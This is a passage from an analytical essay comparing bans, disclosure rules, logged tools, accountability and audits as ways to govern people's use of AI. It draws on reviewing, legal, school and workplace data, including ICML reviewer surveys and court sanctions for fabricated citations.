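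A provider can verify a user's identity without knowing what they intend to do. A security tester may have permission to examine a client's network on Monday and use the same account to break into a former employer's on Friday. Verification mainly changes the penalty. Someone who loses an anonymous account can open another, whereas a verified tester may lose access for good and can expect the provider to know their real name if the police ask. In the deterrence condition, verification therefore raises $F$ as well as $p$. It is less effective against people who can buy identities in bulk, as the networks behind the thousands of fake Claude accounts might be able to do.

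Checking age burdens many more people. A provider can estimate a user's age from their behaviour, but it will sometimes get it wrong, as Anthropic apparently did when it closed the account of the man in China because its system took him for a child. If it asks for proof of age instead, adults have to provide it too. A parental consent rule also requires evidence of who the parent is. Davies reports that after the Raines sued, OpenAI expanded its parental controls, which include alerts to parents when their child appears distressed. The alerts may protect some teenagers, but they also mean that a parent may hear about what a teenager confides in the chatbot.

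The risk to privacy is greatest when the provider can connect a person's legal name to what they asked. Klyman warns that enforcing a usage policy often requires close monitoring of conversations, which can lead to privacy breaches if the company protects the data badly. Courts can also order disclosure. In the stalking case, the judge told OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to the woman's lawyers within days, Bloomberg Government reports. Few people would object to that order, but a provider can just as easily hand over the logs of a user who has done nothing wrong.

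Some legitimate users have a strong reason to avoid such records. Klyman notes that bans on content about illegal drugs can obstruct organisations that try to make drug use less dangerous. Such an organisation could apply for an exception in its own name, but a person who uses drugs and wants the same safety advice would have to identify themselves and admit to a crime. Many would rather go without it.

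## Comparing a ban with permission, disclosure and accountability

People will also partly ignore whatever replaces an unenforceable ban. The useful comparison is therefore between the ban and its alternatives as people would follow them in practice.

For each rule, let $U$ be the amount of AI use, $B$ the average benefit of a use to everyone it affects, and $H$ the average harm. Let $E$ be the gain from what the rule expresses, $T$ the trust it costs, and $C$ the burden on people who obey. The value of the rule is then

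$$V = U \times (B - H) + E - T - C.$$

Each effect should count only once. If a ban's message leads people to use less AI, the lower $U$ already reflects that, so $E$ covers only the message's other effects, such as authors' confidence that a person judged their paper. For the same reason, $C$ leaves out the benefits of AI that people give up when they obey the ban. It covers harms such as false accusations, or losing a promotion to a colleague who broke the rule. Most of these quantities are guesses, but anyone who prefers one rule to another is relying on such guesses anyway.

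### When a ban reduces harm

Suppose a rule-maker cares only about harm, and that people use AI openly if it is allowed and secretly if it is banned. Total harm is the amount of use times the harm of each use, so a ban reduces it only if

$$\frac{H_{\text{hidden}}}{H_{\text{open}}} < \frac{U_{\text{permission}}}{U_{\text{ban}}}.$$

If a ban cuts AI use to a third, it reduces total harm as long as each hidden use does less than three times the harm of an open one.

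Data from the ICML conference produce two very different values for the ratio on the right. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 91.5 percent of reviewers under the permissive policy and 22.5 percent under the ban said they had used an LLM, a ratio of about 4.1. The text classifier Pangram marked 64.6 percent of reviews from the randomised permissive group and 51.8 percent from the randomised ban group as not fully human-written, a ratio of about 1.25. The ban therefore fails if hidden use is more than about four times as harmful as open use according to the survey, or more than about 25 percent more harmful according to Pangram.

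The gap exists partly because the survey counted any AI use, while Pangram could detect only AI text in the review. If the ban mainly stopped reviewers from asking chatbots about papers, only the survey would show that effect. The survey probably also understates use under the ban, which would make its ratio too high.

The survey groups were not randomised either, and many reviewers had asked for the policy they got, but this seems to explain only a small part of the gap. Among reviewers who got the policy they had asked for, Pangram marked 71 percent of reviews as not fully human-written under the permissive policy and 41 percent under the ban, a ratio of only 1.7. The ratio was similar, at 1.9, in the conference's hidden check for people who pasted in a chatbot's answer. The check flagged about 2.9 percent of reviews under the permissive policy and 1.5 percent under the ban, though these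 groups were not randomised.

This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how harmful hidden AI use in reviewing is compared with open use. Hidden use could be more harmful, because the permissive policy let reviewers upload papers only to chatbots that did not train on them, and a reviewer who is already breaking a ban may not check whether a chatbot does. But a reviewer afraid of being caught may also read the chatbot's answer more carefully and rewrite it, which could make hidden use less harmful.

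The condition also assumes that nobody hides permitted use, and permission looks worse if much of that use is hidden. In the Melbourne survey, 42 percent of employees at least sometimes avoided revealing their AI use. If people hid the same share of permitted use, the break-even point on the classifier's figures would rise from 1.25 to about 1.5.

### Counting the benefits too

A rule-maker who looks only at harm will ban too much. The hypothetical figures below assume that each use of AI brings a benefit of 3 points and that hidden use is twice as harmful as open use. The table shows $U \times (B - H)$ per 100 reviewers (self-reports) or 100 reviews (classifier).

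| Harm of an open use and a hidden use | Measure of use | Permission | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Self-reports | +183 | +23 |
| 1 and 2 | Classifier | +129 | +52 |
| 5 and 10 | Self-reports | −183 | −158 |
| 5 and 10 | Classifier | −129 | −363 |

In the first row, the ban halves total harm, from about 92 points to 45, but still does worse than permission because it removes most of the benefit. To make up the difference, its expressive gains would have to exceed the trust it loses and the burden it adds by 160 points. The ban does better only in the third row, where each use does more harm than good and the ban prevents most of it. If the classifier's figures are right, the same ban makes things much worse.

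### Disclosure rules

If people follow a disclosure rule, editors know what to check and colleagues can learn from each other's AI use. People also give up less by obeying than they would under a ban, because they can still benefit from AI. But proving that someone falsely denied using AI is as hard as proving that someone broke a ban, and those who answer honestly face the social penalty for disclosure.

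In computer science, many authors do disclose AI use. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI statements in 64 percent of papers submitted to the conference ICLR 2026 and 40 percent of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, against about 0.1 percent in the earlier study of journals. The 109 researchers they surveyed cared most about AI that helped design the research or worked with little supervision, but authors mostly disclosed polishing text and editing code. Most statements did not say that the authors took responsibility for the AI-assisted work, and 95 submissions contained the same statement word for word.

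The rules themselves are partly to blame. Most conferences with a disclosure policy borrow it from one of four professional societies, none of which specifies what details a statement should include. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies from open-source software projects and found that 137 required disclosure, while 131 gave no guidance on it. According to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), some policies require disclosure only for "significant" or "meaningful" use and leave contributors to decide what that means.

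People also skip declarations of AI use. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) cites a British business school where 74 percent of students did not complete a mandatory one. Of the 41 freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 16 said they disclosed AI use only if the client asked, and three said they would not disclose it at all. Clients who want to know should therefore ask a specific question. Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which a reviewer could write, for example, that an LLM helped to check a particular theorem.

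Even an honest declaration may be wrong. Saha and colleagues found that a chatbot asked to polish a review can add new points, especially if it also has the paper. A reviewer may therefore honestly report "polishing" and still submit criticism that came from the chatbot. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) argues more generally that disclosure does little to show whether anyone verified the work.

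### A logged tool

A rule-maker can also supply an LLM and record how people use it. NeurIPS is testing this with reviewers who volunteered in 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns the reviewer to work unaided, use a built-in LLM freely, or use it with structured guidance. The system records everything the reviewer types and every answer from the LLM, but replaces names with random strings. The organisers can therefore learn how reviewers use AI but can't use the log to punish anyone, which should make reviewers less wary of the tool. NeurIPS's description of the experiment contains no results.

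Logs can show conduct that people might not report in a survey. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and chatbots, and found that students sought answers in 92 percent of conversations with an unrestricted chatbot and 66.5 percent of those with tools designed to limit answer-seeking.

The supplied tool can also be safer. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes a chatbot that a children's hospital launched in November 2023, which staff could use with patient information. A nurse who uses it to summarise a patient's notes does not have to send them to a public service. In the formula, this lowers $H$ without lowering $U$.

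Providing an approved AI tool works only if people use it, and some prefer another one. Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, gave 132 programming students one of four versions of a teaching chatbot. Twenty of them said they had also used an outside chatbot, usually because the official one did not help enough. The share was 23 percent for the version students liked least, which had access to their code but only asked them questions, and 9 to 15 percent for the others, a difference that chance could explain. In a survey of employees reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 52 percent said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33 percent said the tools fully met their needs.

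The largest figures come from Netskope, a company that sells software for monitoring and blocking AI use. Among people using AI at its customers' workplaces, the share using personal accounts fell from 78 to 47 percent in a year, while the share using accounts managed by their employer rose from 25 to 62 percent. But the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period, so for every 78 people using personal accounts at the start, there were about 141 a year later. Supplying accounts seems to have attracted many new users without reducing the number using personal ones, though that number might have grown even more if employers hadn't supplied accounts. The figures also exclude AI use on private phones, which Netskope can't monitor.

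Logging also reduces trust. An employee who wants to ask an embarrassing question about a basic part of the job may use a private chatbot because the official one keeps a record.

### Responsibility for the result

Under an accountability rule, people may use any tool but are responsible for what they hand in, including mistakes they make without AI. The rule exposes bad work if someone checks it, but doesn't show who used AI.

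American courts have tried accountability on a large scale. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, and lawyers have cited them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an early case listed in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a New York court fined the lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars. The court needed no special rule on AI, because lawyers were already responsible for what they filed. Some rules now spell out this duty. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Unlike a ban on ChatGPT, such a rule also covers errors from specialised legal research tools, which, according to a 2025 article the library cites, produce false information 17 to 33 percent of the time.

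Fake citations are unusually easy to catch because anyone can look up a case, and the other side's lawyers have a reason to do so. Those lawyers can now recover the cost of their time. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found the fakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Deterrence depends partly on the chance of being caught, and this raises that chance without anyone monitoring how lawyers work.

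Even so, many lawyers still don't check their citations, although the check takes minutes and the penalties are public. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which uses Charlotin's database, counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The count doesn't show whether the penalties deterred anyone, because lawyers' use of AI probably grew too and opponents learned to look for fakes.

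Holding people responsible for their work is harder when its quality is difficult to judge. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that had been lengthened without adding anything useful. A conference that judged reviews this way might reward reviewers who let a chatbot pad their text. Both of ICML's policies made reviewers fully responsible for their reviews and threatened discipline for invented content, so the trial can't show what responsibility achieves by itself.

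The rule also fails when the harm doesn't appear in the result. A reader can't tell from a perfect contract summary that a solicitor pasted the client's file into a public chatbot, or from a good essay what the student learned. Ansari cites a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in which unguided access to AI greatly improved their performance in maths practice but lowered their scores in an exam taken without AI.

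### Occasional audits

In an audit, the rule-maker examines a few cases closely. Suppose a teacher receives 200 essays and questions 20 randomly chosen students about their work for 15 minutes each. This takes five hours, while questioning everyone would take 50. If the questions expose 70 percent of the selected students who don't understand what they handed in, each such student in the class has a 7 percent chance of being caught. A penalty equivalent to 100 hours of extra work would deter a student who expected to save less than seven hours by handing in such an essay.

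This audit shows whether students can explain their work, which is often what the teacher wants to know, but not whether they used AI. A student who used a chatbot and understood the result passes, while a nervous student who wrote every word may fail. A poor performance should therefore lead to a second conversation before any penalty.

Universities seem to be moving in this direction. Of the 55 policy documents that Ansari examined, only four prohibited AI by default, and 21 mentioned oral checks or checks on how the work was produced. Of the 23 that took a position on AI detectors, 16 rejected them and one required them. The sample is weighted towards Britain and the English-speaking world, and about ten of the documents are publishers' policies for authors. The 55 documents also record only what institutions say, so they don't show that audits reduce misuse.

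Audits that rely on a text detector bring back the problem of false accusations, and they can also lower the quality of the work. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that under some conditions this happens even if the feature the detector penalises is a flaw. Suppose a writer does better work with a chatbot than alone, but the chatbot's mannerisms would trigger the detector and take too long to remove. The writer then works alone, and the text loses the chatbot's better arguments as well as its mannerisms.

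### Where a ban still wins

Severe harm favours a ban as long as secrecy doesn't make the harm much worse. If someone uses AI to make a sexual image of a classmate, the victim suffers just as much whether or not the model's owner knows about it. Any reduction in use is therefore a gain, and no legitimate benefit is lost. The case for a ban is weaker when a nurse asks a chatbot about a drug dose, because a nurse who has to hide the question can't ask a colleague to check the answer. A ban that stopped a fifth of such questions and drove the rest into hiding would increase total harm if hidden use were more than 1.25 times as harmful as open use.

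A ban also works well if people lose little by obeying it. Netskope reports that 90 percent of organisations block some AI applications that they consider unsafe or useless for their business. The one they blocked most often was ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector, because people have to paste in the text they want checked. The number of AI applications Netskope tracks rose fivefold in a year, to more than 1,600, while the number in use at the average organisation rose only from six to eight. The blocks are technical, and most organisations would never have used most of the new applications anyway. But an employee who has a good approved chatbot has little reason to get round a block on a worse one.

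The remaining case is a ban that expresses a norm most people already share. ICML's total ban did not, since at least 93 percent of each group that Kim and colleagues surveyed would let reviewers use LLMs for something. Far fewer respondents supported letting an LLM draft a review or identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses, so more of the community would support a ban on those uses, although it would be harder to enforce than a total ban.

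Some online communities seem to have gained from a ban of this kind. Within months of ChatGPT's release, 18 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, banned AI-generated answers. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared them with similar communities that had no ban. The bans increased the number of questions by 13 percent on average, mainly on topics where AI was unreliable and people valued contact with each other. In the formula, this is a gain in $E$, since people came for answers from other people. But the share of questions that received an accepted answer in the usual time fell by 3.3 percent.

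Moderators enforced these bans by deleting answers and suspending accounts, and every answer was public, so an unenforced ban might have achieved less. The data also come from a time when chatbots made many more mistakes. Ma and colleagues found no significant effect on questions or answers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics communities.
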